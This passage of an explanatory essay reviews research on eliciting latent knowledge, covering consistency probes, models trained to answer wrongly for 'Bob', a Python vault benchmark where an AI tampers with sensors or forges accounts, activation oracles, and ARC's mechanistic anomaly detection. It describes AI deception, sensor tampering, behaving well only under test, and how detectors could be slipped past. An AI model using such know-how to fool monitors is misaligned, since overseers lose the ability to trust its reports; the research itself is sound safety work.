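They then tested 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one. They represented each intermediate concept by the average activity it produced in other texts, and split this into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's verbalizable part changed the answer to fit the new concept in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also held the verbalizable part fixed,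 the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

Other processing doesn't depend on these representations. In one experiment, researchers replaced the model's verbalizable representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a Spanish passage. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Results were similar across eight passages.

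Nobody has directly measured how much of the computation lies outside the verbalizable part, but Gurnee and colleagues provide two rough indications. The verbalizable part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, beyond what random directions would explain. At most about 15% of the features in their sparse autoencoders line up with it, once they exclude features that just produce the next word. Variance measures how much the activations change from one text to another, so it isn't a measure of computation. A large signal may have little effect, and the experiments with swapped concepts show that a small one can determine an answer.

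Regarding the other 90% as alien would also be a mistake. Among the features outside the verbalizable part, Gurnee and colleagues found one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for section headings in academic papers, both of which people understand easily once someone points them out. But the lens can only find concepts that have a word in the model's vocabulary, so it could not have discovered one that people lack. Some of its results made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether those were noise or concepts they had failed to recognise.

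A further experiment suggests that reading this part of the network may not reveal the truth. The researchers gave the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" became much more prominent in the lens. They also took a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, and removed the verbalizable part from it. This probe barely reacted to the instruction, though it reacted strongly to real Python. The verbalizable part therefore contained what the model had been told to imagine, while other activity still reflected the language the code was actually written in. A reporter that read only the verbalizable part could say that the diamond was safe because the model was thinking about a safe diamond.

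### Is there an ontology to identify?

Someone could accept all this evidence and still doubt that a network has an ontology. Perhaps it has very many heuristics that each work in certain contexts, and researchers impose concepts on them afterwards. There would then be no correct mapping from its concepts to ours, only more or less convenient ones. This would be close to the messy mismatch that most worried Christiano and colleagues.

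Researchers can test the objection by changing a supposed variable and checking whether everything that depends on it changes accordingly. Gurnee and colleagues did this with questions about a country, such as its capital, language and continent. Replacing one country with another produced the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, which would be hard to explain if the model used a separate mechanism for each question. They also gave the model inputs that mixed two countries. The activations were mixed too in the early layers, but from about a third of the way through the network they settled on one country or the other, as a variable with distinct values should.

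The same replacement failed in all 48 trials with number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside its verbalizable part, or may represent them in directions that don't match the words. So a successful replacement is good evidence for a variable, but a failed one may only mean that the researchers changed the wrong thing.

The Spanish passage gives the objection more support. After the replacement, the model answered questions as though the passage were French but continued it as though it were Spanish, so the language the model takes the passage to be in depends on which behaviour you look at. The researchers caused this conflict themselves, but the imagined Python shows that an ordinary instruction can also make different parts of a network represent different things. A translation map would therefore have to specify which part counts.

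The objection would be stronger if better methods kept producing incompatible lists of concepts, or if an accurate account of how a network handles "diamond" had to describe each context separately and ended up nearly as long as a description of the whole network. It would be weaker if several methods that don't start from human words found the same variables, and if changing those variables had the predicted effects in tasks that weren't used to find them. So far, the best evidence of this latter kind involves familiar concepts, such as countries, in models trained on human text.

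Even if the objection is right, there is still a fact about whether the diamond is in the vault, and the network's predictions may depend on it. A function could map the network's complete internal state to the correct answer even if no part of the network represents the diamond. But developers couldn't find that function by searching for a diamond variable, so they would again have to train a reporter on questions they can already answer.

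## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones: experiments from 2022 to 2026

The theorem by Friedl and colleagues does not establish how often training on easy questions produces a human simulator instead of an honest reporter. Researchers can get some idea by training a reporter on easy questions and testing it on harder ones.

Researchers need the answers to score a reporter on hard questions, so they usually choose questions with known answers and withhold some of those answers during training. A good score then shows that the reporter can answer questions it had no labels for, but not that it can answer questions beyond human knowledge.

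### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels, since labels contain people's mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question.

They write each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the language model's activations for both. From each activation they subtract the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" no longer tell the two groups apart. A linear probe then turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

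[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. Some made-up answers show why the method needs both:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss doesn't determine which side is "true", because a probe that swaps every answer does equally well. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with its answers as given and with them swapped, then kept the better result, so they used a little information about the right answers.

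Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review was positive. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. They also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to encourage the models to go on answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

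This is evidence that the reporter tracks something other than what the model is about to say. It isn't evidence against the human simulator, which would also answer correctly, because anyone can tell whether a film review is positive.

### What else passes the consistency test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, whether or not that property reflects knowledge. If h is 1 when a question has the property, such as containing the letter k, and 0 when it doesn't, then a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. A probe that tracks the property "a person would say yes", which is the human simulator, therefore also has zero loss.

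A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. Wherever such a probe disagrees with the property h, replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The new probe's answers now follow h, and its loss is the same as before. (For this result Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrical version of the loss, since the original slightly favours low probabilities.)

These theorems prove that the wrong probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can't represent every property, and truth may be the easiest to find. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. In a substantial number of the 50 training runs, CCS instead perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed"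 prompts.

Real data often contains opinions, and these can mislead probes. When the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice sorts texts by topic and always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answers about companies, though they did fairly well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. In the simpler version, for example, a probe could predict her opinion by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice.

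Their test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, comes closer to the original worry. The probes on Chinchilla did poorly with a plain prompt and better with an added instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. If the probes had found what the model knew, this instruction shouldn't have mattered.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to run into the same difficulty. Representing the beliefs of political parties, famous people and people with various superstitions would help a model predict internet text, and many of these sets of beliefs are consistent too. Burns had suggested that there might be few enough truth-like features to list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024),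 a follow-up that changes how CCS normalises the activations, likewise treats as unproven the assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after normalisation.

Ordinary probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments. Labels easily rule out a probe that tracks the word "banana", and if Alice is wrong about something the labellers know, labels also rule out a probe that tracks her opinion. But they don't rule out a probe that tracks what the labellers themselves believe.

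### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that behave as though they know the truth but sometimes say something else. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, the model with "Bob" in its prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 37 + 15 = 52 and accepts 37 + 15 = 62. In the state capitals task, it picks the largest city. They fine-tuned eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of twelve such tasks, which produced 96 quirky models.

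They trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. In the addition task, "hard" meant that the smaller of the two numbers was large. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On average, a probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, so it recovered

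(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76%

of the gap, or 75% before rounding. Without the step up in difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%.

Because Alice's answers are true, a probe could fit the training labels by tracking either the truth or what the model is about to answer. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers instead. A developer therefore has to choose the right layer without seeing the correct answers to the hard questions. Mallen and colleagues propose using the earliest layer where the probe does nearly as well on the easy questions as it does at its best layer. The rule is sensible, but they arrived at it partly by looking at how these same models behaved.

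CCS recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to the easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. The method was attractive because it needs no labels, so developers could use it on exactly those hard questions. On one model, Mistral 7B, varying the form of the prompts also reduced CCS's recovery from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled probe's recovery fell only from 87% to 83%.

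The labelled probes favour the direct translator by a good margin. But Mallen and colleagues say they couldn't use questions that experts find hard, because they would have had no answers to compare with. Fine-tuning had also rewarded the models for giving correct answers under Alice's name, so the truth had to be available somewhere inside them. The probes could instead have tracked Bob's answers, whose mistakes follow a simple rule that the model applies when it sees his name. If a simulated person did careful arithmetic and slipped only on difficult sums, their answers to easy questions would be much harder to tell apart from the truth, but nobody had trained the models to represent such a person.

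A score of 0.79 also means that the probe ranks a false statement above a true one in about a fifth of such pairs. Mallen and colleagues argue that a method like this can still be useful if its mistakes differ from those of the model and human judges. That makes sense when the method provides a second opinion, but it is less reassuring when an agent searches a million plans for the one with the best score.

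### The vault, written in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, came closest to reproducing the vault. They generated thousands of short Python programs in which a vault is a list containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three sensors then report how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector overwrites two of the sensors so that they always report a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, so all three sensors report that everything is fine.

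The training data consisted of 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all the sensors reported that the diamond was there when it was gone. A network with 350 million parameters learned to predict the sensor readings. The researchers then had to turn it into a detector that scored real diamonds higher than fake ones, without labels showing which untrusted programs had fake diamonds.

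Here the reporter could instead have learned something close to the human simulator. On the trusted programs, all three sensors report a diamond exactly when there is one, so a reporter that predicts the sensors fits every label. The network was certain to represent what the sensors would report, because it had learned to predict them.

The most successful methods got round this by using the untrusted programs as well. In some of these the sensors disagree, often because someone tampered with one sensor and missed another. One method trains a probe to distinguish such programs from the trusted ones, and then looks for the same signs where all the sensors report a diamond. It ranked a real diamond above a fake one 93% of the time. Another trains a probe to distinguish trusted programs with a diamond from untrusted ones that seem to have one, on the theory that the fakes will look stranger,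 and it scored 91%. Both beat the simple approach of training on the trusted programs alone. (Roger and colleagues describe these results in one place as close to those of a probe trained on the true labels, and in another as not close.)

They also tried three other settings, with mixed success:

- In stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may forge its accounts, the search for signs of tampering helped but remained far from perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 50%, which means that they preferred the forgeries.
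- In an artificial task about rewriting texts, the same search beat the simple methods but not a probe trained on the true labels.
- When the question was whether a computer program was correct or merely passed its tests, nothing did much better than the simplest methods.

The difference may arise because failed tampering left no strong evidence in the last two settings. The best methods in the Python vault depend on such evidence, so they wouldn't help in ARC's worst case, where there may be none. A real thief or AI may well leave some, since tampering with several sensors at once is difficult and early attempts tend to fail.

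It is less clear whether the detectors used the network's knowledge about diamonds. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the results hardly changed. They took this as a hint that the network relied mostly on patterns in the generated programs rather than on an understanding of Python. Anyone who reads Python can also work out whether the diamond is still there, so the questions hidden from the detector were not hard for people.

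These experiments also didn't test the detectors against anything trying to get past them. When Roger and colleagues tested how to set the threshold, they aimed to let through 5% of the fake diamonds, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. Those rates are impressive on a fixed set of programs, but if an AI generated 1,000 different ways to fake a diamond, about 38 would pass the first probe.

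### When the harder question needs a different calculation

Later studies tested whether a probe trained to detect truth in one kind of statement works on others. For simple facts, it often does. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) took probes trained on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions in six subject areas. The probes failed in all six areas with Llama-2-7B, but worked in four with Llama-3.1-8B and in all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This suggests that more capable models may have a more general representation of truth, at least for simple facts.

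In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the difficulty instead. Their simplest statements were like "The city of Paris is in France." Harder ones required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and reported the most detail on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

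In the early layers of that model, a probe trained on simple statements got almost every negated statement wrong. It had apparently learned to distinguish true from false only in sentences without "not". By the middle layers, the same training produced a probe that worked on both. A developer who tested only simple statements would have seen nearly perfect scores in either case.

Probes generalized less well on counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the activations contained the answer, but the probe trained on the easier task mostly missed it, achieving only about a fifth of the other probe's improvement over chance. Poulis and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model can tell whether exactly two of two cities are in France by checking two facts, without counting. The two-city statements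 look like easier versions of the five-city ones, but the model probably works them out differently.

Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two or three. Those results are harder to interpret, because probes trained on the harder sums also did poorly. The model may not have worked out the answers, or it may have stored them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Poulis and colleagues add that their harder statements are also longer, so length may account for some of the failures.

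Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement changed the directions that the probes found. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but very well (0.96) with it. Training on more varied data may also help. According to Poulis and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on a single task didn't transfer to others, but training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer.

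People can easily count five cities, so "hard" here means hard for the model. People would also judge all the statements correctly, so the human simulator is an unlikely explanation for the probes' errors. The probes instead picked up the word "not" or a shortcut for short lists. Such errors are still a problem for finding the direct translator, because a probe trained on questions about a vault could stop tracking the truth on questions about a power grid, even if it isn't simulating a person.

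### Asking another model what the activations mean

A probe answers one question. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers any question about them in ordinary words, which makes it much more like the reporter in ARC's report. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They put placeholders in the oracle's prompt and, after an early layer, changed the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder to

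h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is an activation from the model under study. The formula gives v the same size as h, so the oracle receives its direction at a standard strength.

The training set contained about a million examples. Some questions were about the instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and others asked for the words before or after the passage that produced the activations. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training took the equivalent of 90 hours on a single graphics chip. This is little computation by the standard that Christiano and colleagues set for training a reporter.

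Karvonen and colleagues tested whether their oracles could discover secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. They could recover the word by clever prompting or by looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models of this type, with 90% ordinary conversation mixed into the training to make the secret less conspicuous. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, the oracle identified coded instructions that a model followed but was trained not to reveal 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

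Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Two of these models are fairly capable, but all four are well behind the strongest systems of 2026. The oracles were tested on four auditing tasks, including finding out what kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give. They equalled or beat every other method on three of the four, though prompting remained highly competitive.

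The researchers knew the secrets, so once again the answers were hidden but not hard. But the experiments did rule out one important kind of cheating. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the text the model was reading and then answer from that text alone. This is very close to human simulation, because the oracle reports what any reader could conclude. Such an oracle would pass most of the training questions but couldn't name a secret word that appears nowhere in the text, so each correct answer is evidence that the oracle reads something more. The oracle got 21% correct on the hidden words, so it evidently doesn't do this reliably.

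*Building Better Activation Oracles* also criticizes existing oracles for giving vague or made-up answers and no way to check that an answer reflects the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle never mentions tampering, the reason may be a blind spot rather than the absence of tampering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", and averages over both orders of the two options in case the order affects the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead uses a second personality inside the model to do the reporting, with direct access to the model's internal states.

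### What "easy in practice" has meant so far

In these experiments, reading the truth from a network was fairly easy when people had labelled similar questions, the network handled easy and hard questions in the same way, and nobody was trying to fool the person reading it. Under those conditions, a simple linear probe was often most of what was needed. These results are better than the worst-case argument suggests, though far short of what the owner of the vault needs. A developer who wants to catch a model giving answers it "knows" to be wrong could reasonably use such a probe today.

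These experiments have hardly tested whether training on easy questions produces a human simulator. A proper test needs a network that represents what people would believe, and those beliefs must match the training labels but be wrong on the test questions. Bob's errors and the Python sensors meet versions of these conditions, but neither involves a well-informed person who has been fooled. A large network trained on human writing is much more likely to represent such a person than a small one trained on Python. The better results with larger models are therefore only partly reassuring, because larger models may represent the truth more clearly but probably represent human opinion more clearly too.

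Existing methods allow a fairer test. Mallen and colleagues mention "sandwiching", in which researchers supervise a model using people who know less than it does and then check the results with experts who know more. For example, medical novices could label the questions they find easy, and doctors could list other questions that novices confidently get wrong. A reporter trained on the novices' correct labels could then either give the doctors' answers or repeat the novices' mistakes, and its score on the doctors' list would show which it had learned to do. But doctors and novices share most of their concepts, so a success wouldn't show that the same training works when the truth involves concepts that no doctor has.

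## Identifying a concept by the reason for a prediction: ARC's work from 2022 to 2026

Probes and reporters have to learn what "diamond" corresponds to inside a network. ARC had counterexamples to all its penalties on the reporter, and during 2022 it shifted almost entirely to an approach that skips this step. Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late that year, describes it. Developers would first explain why the predictor so often forecasts a video of an undisturbed diamond. When it forecasts such a video for a new plan, they would ask whether it does so for the same reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, it looks for inputs that the network handles in an unusual way, even if they seem normal.

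ARC wants to use the network's weights and the kind of inputs it receives to explain why it predicts a diamond. Saying that training made the network match reality is true but doesn't help, since it is just as true when the network correctly predicts a fake. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement, so they reflect light the same way from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, and the original explanation no longer applies.

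### Gliders in the Game of Life

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* shows how this could pick out an object that nobody has defined.

1. Scientists observe a Game of Life grid through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At each time step, a sensor reports whether its cell is alive. The scientists don't know the rules of the game.
2. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. In fact this happens on 0.01% of steps, 100 times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a "glider".
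3. They train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose it works by filling a grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, running the game for 1,000 steps and reading off the two cells. Its readings show the same excess.
4. They look for an explanation of the excess inside the model. If every cell were independent of the others, the share of live cells would fall from 10% to 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two, and the sensors would have nothing to do with each other. So they add a chain of events. With a probability of about 0.004% per cell, five live cells happen to form a certain pattern. If the cells ahead are empty, the rules move this pattern one cell along the diagonal every four steps, so it sets off A and then, 25 × 4 = 100 steps later, B.
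5. When B next fires 100 steps after A, they check whether those events occurred in the model. If the pattern appeared and nothing got in its way, it was a glider. Otherwise it was a coincidence or something else.

The explanation predicts a rate of about 0.004%, less than half the true rate, partly because it leaves out gliders that form after the first step. But the predicted rate is still 40 times the rate for independent sensors.

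The scientists contributed only the observation that B tends to fire 100 steps after A. The five cells came from the explanation, and no one has to understand the explanation to do the check in the last step. In this example, the scientists could read the explanation and see what a glider is. They couldn't do that for a model with trillions of parameters, so ARC wants a program to do the checking.

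A realistic explanation would have several parts. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and another pattern, the acorn, accounts for the remaining 0.01%. The scientists don't know which part is which, but they believe that gliders account for at least 99.9%. Given a new case, the program searches for parts it can drop so that the rest still explains 99.9% of the correlation in the training data but doesn't explain the new case. It can drop acorns but not gliders, so it flags only the cases that depend on an acorn.

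### One concept at a time

The translation map τ has to cover every human concept that matters for a goal. With this approach, the developers need only a regularity in their observations that depends on the diamond, and training data with almost no tampering. The explanation of that regularity can stay in the predictor's own terms, whether the predictor treats diamonds as basic objects or as arrangements of atoms. The approach provides much less than a reporter would, only a judgment on whether the diamond appears safe for the usual reason. It doesn't help with concepts that people can't connect to any pattern of observations.

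ARC's approach also defines things partly by their history. Yudkowsky has used putting a strawberry on a plate as a test for alignment. ARC would define a strawberry as the usual cause of a certain combination of shape, colour, seeds and flavour. An atom-for-atom replica wouldn't count, because a copying machine would have caused that combination instead of the way strawberries grow. The author first took this for a bug but came to think it was right, because an AI asked to move you across town shouldn't be able to do it by killing you and assembling a perfect copy at the other end. De Blanc's procedure could confuse a diamond with a glass copy that behaved identically, whereas ARC's approach could distinguish them by their histories.

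The same strictness is a problem when something good happens in a new way. If the training data contains no attempted robberies and the AI stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in training. The program may flag the defence just as it would flag a fake.

To fix this, ARC proposed using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the latest cause they share. The program then has to explain each sensor's reading in the new case and the correlation between them in the training data. With the clever defence, both readings are explained by the diamond being safe, which also explains why the sensors agree. If the sensors have been tampered with, the program can explain the camera's reading by one act of tampering and the plate's by another, without using the usual reason for their agreement, so it flags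 the case. ARC wasn't sure this would work, and mostly put it aside until it had a clearer idea of what an explanation is.

### A definition, a search and a test

The plan in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* depends on defining "explanation", finding explanations of important behaviour, and checking whether a given case of that behaviour is due to a given explanation.

Nobody expects to prove how a large network behaves, so ARC instead wants to formalise what mathematicians call a heuristic argument. The usual example is whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. About 1 in every ln n numbers near n is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)², which is about 1 in 190 near a million. The sum of these probabilities over all n is infinite, so there should be infinitely many pairs. The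 two are not in fact independent, since n + 2 is odd whenever n is, but correcting for this and for divisibility by other small primes only raises the estimate by about a third. Mathematicians find the argument convincing, although nobody has proved the conclusion.

ARC believes that when a simple argument of this kind gives a badly wrong answer, some structure always explains why. This is the no-coincidence principle, a name that comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. For example, a reversible circuit on three bits rearranges the eight possible strings. There are 8! = 40,320 possible arrangements, so a random one would leave every string unchanged with probability 1 in 40,320. For ten bits, the chance is 1 in 1,024!, which is negligible. If a long jumble of gates nevertheless returns every string unchanged, ARC expects there to be a reason that doesn't take much longer to describe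 than the circuit.

In 2022 ARC named the main technical risk as the possibility that an explanation for a prediction exists but is impossible to find. It hoped to build the explanation during training. A network such as GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the explanation might need no more parameters than the network. Each small change to the network would then require only a small change to the explanation.

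This isn't quite right even for the Game of Life. Its rules fit into about 200 bits, but explaining a correlation might involve a pattern of 250 cells. However, a pattern can only cause a noticeable correlation if it appears fairly often when the model runs, so a search that takes no more computation than running the model should find it. ARC found this plausible but couldn't prove it. It also argued that a failure here might reveal a worse problem. If no feasible search can distinguish safe plans from tampering, even with perfect labels, then the predictor doesn't "know" the difference in any useful sense, so there is no knowledge to elicit.

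The check on new cases could also go wrong by flagging every case, since every case has some rare feature. Suppose an ordinary glider appears while a distant cell, number 33,004, is alive, which almost never happened in training. The program could split the explanation into "gliders when cell 33,004 is alive" and "gliders when it is dead", and drop the first part. The remaining part would still explain nearly all the training data but not the new case, so the program would flag it. ARC hopes to prevent this by letting the program drop only parts that were already separate in the original explanation.

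### Matolcsi's criticisms

David Matolcsi worked as a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the plan. He then published a series of posts about the plan's obstacles, and ARC pointed its readers to the series.

His biggest fear was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of an election and the events that led to it, but none of that history is in the weights, so an explanation of the network has to treat the pairing as a brute fact about the training data. If it can also treat "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" as a brute fact, it could miss the deception it was meant to reveal.

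As Matolcsi understood it, ARC planned to give the search for explanations limited computation and a score that rewarded explaining the important things first, rather than draw a line between the two. He saw no way to design such a score. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects them. A score that rewards deeper explanations might lead the search to reinvent Newton's physics, and it could use up its computation before it reached anything related to deception. The score would have to be limited to what the network itself has learned, and he doubted that this even made sense.

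Some explanations also have to refer to what someone is trying to do. You can expect food in the shop tomorrow without knowing how the staff order it, because they are competent and it's their job to fill the shelves. An explanation of what the vault's cameras show will need steps like this too. But "a competent AI is trying to make the cameras show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the video.

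Matolcsi also expected many false alarms. If robbers attack with nanobots and the AI defeats them with its own, it is unclear whether the diamond has stayed in place for the usual reason. He suspected that even a new kind of drill would cause a false alarm, while his colleagues expected that only something stranger would. ARC's idea for distinguishing such cases from tampering was that half-finished tampering looks odd. Removing half the steps of an honest defence may let the thief succeed, but both cameras will then show the empty vault, whereas a half-finished deception may leave only one camera showing the diamond.

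Matolcsi thought this was clever, but the test fails when the thief also tries to tamper with the cameras. An honest AI would then defend each camera, and removing half of its defences would make the cameras disagree, so the test would flag the honest AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

He put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He still thought the research might produce a useful technique along the way.

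### How ARC replied

One of his former colleagues replied that the best argument for the research rested on a more modest goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks. They first hoped this theory could avoid the question of brute facts. After more discussion, they accepted Matolcsi's point that any realistic use of it in alignment would raise the question, because the models that matter learn from real data. They still thought the question would be easier to answer once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

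In 2026, Christiano gave a bolder reply. ARC no longer accepts facts about a computation without an explanation. Suppose a chess program is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen. In 2025, ARC might have accepted this as a regularity, but it now expects to derive the figure from the rules and the two players' networks. Only facts about the outside world, such as which name follows "Barack", can come from data.

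Christiano also said that the plan no longer seems to need anything like the allocation that worried Matolcsi. During training, the search now builds a single explanation of all the structure the network has learned, with roughly as many parameters as the network, so it doesn't have to choose which behaviours to explain, as it did under the earlier plan. A program then uses this explanation to answer particular questions, spending more computation when it needs a more precise answer. The explanation can leave out the endless unimportant details because the program can work them out when a question requires them.

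ARC must still choose which facts about the data to include, and would prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would have to derive it from simpler facts. Christiano conceded that this part had received less attention and that the changes make the plan look a lot more ambitious. The reply addresses the choice between apples and deception, but it relies on explaining everything the network has learned. If that takes far more resources than training, ARC will again have to decide what to leave out.

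### Better predictions than sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gave the research a more concrete goal. Developers usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on random inputs. With k inputs, the average squared error of the estimate is σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the network's output. The matching sampling principle claims that, for any network, there is an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of its parameter list that allows a program to

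- estimate the network's average output with a squared error of at most σ²/k,
- use no more than a fixed multiple of the computation needed to run k inputs, and
- work mechanistically, from the structure of the network.

(The explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer, so the full version requires accurate answers, on average, to randomly chosen questions.)

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the program must never assume that inputs it hasn't tried behave like the ones it has. Suppose a network accepts about a million possible inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and 100 trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic program would put it at about 100 in a million, or 0.0001, unless the explanation gave a reason why the other inputs would also give 1. Refusing to generalize from the trials is unreasonable for an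 ordinary network, but useful for one that behaves well only when it is being tested.

Structure can also help estimate the probability of events too rare to sample. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately with about 3 million runs in all.

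ARC also has a version of the principle in which finding the explanation takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation used in training. In his 2026 overview for ARC, Michael Winer explains why researchers would have to watch the training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could recover the structure afterwards, but an observer might record it as it formed. This makes the plan hard to apply to a finished network, and Matolcsi mentions a company that only wants to keep adapting an old one.

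ARC's main result so far, reported in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), is an estimation method for simple, untrained networks with random weights. The method tracks an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it beat sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, and in some cases matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It can be slower on real hardware, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise it. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC to improve such methods, notes that they break down as networks get deeper. The contest, which has a prize pool of at least $100,000, also starts with random networks.

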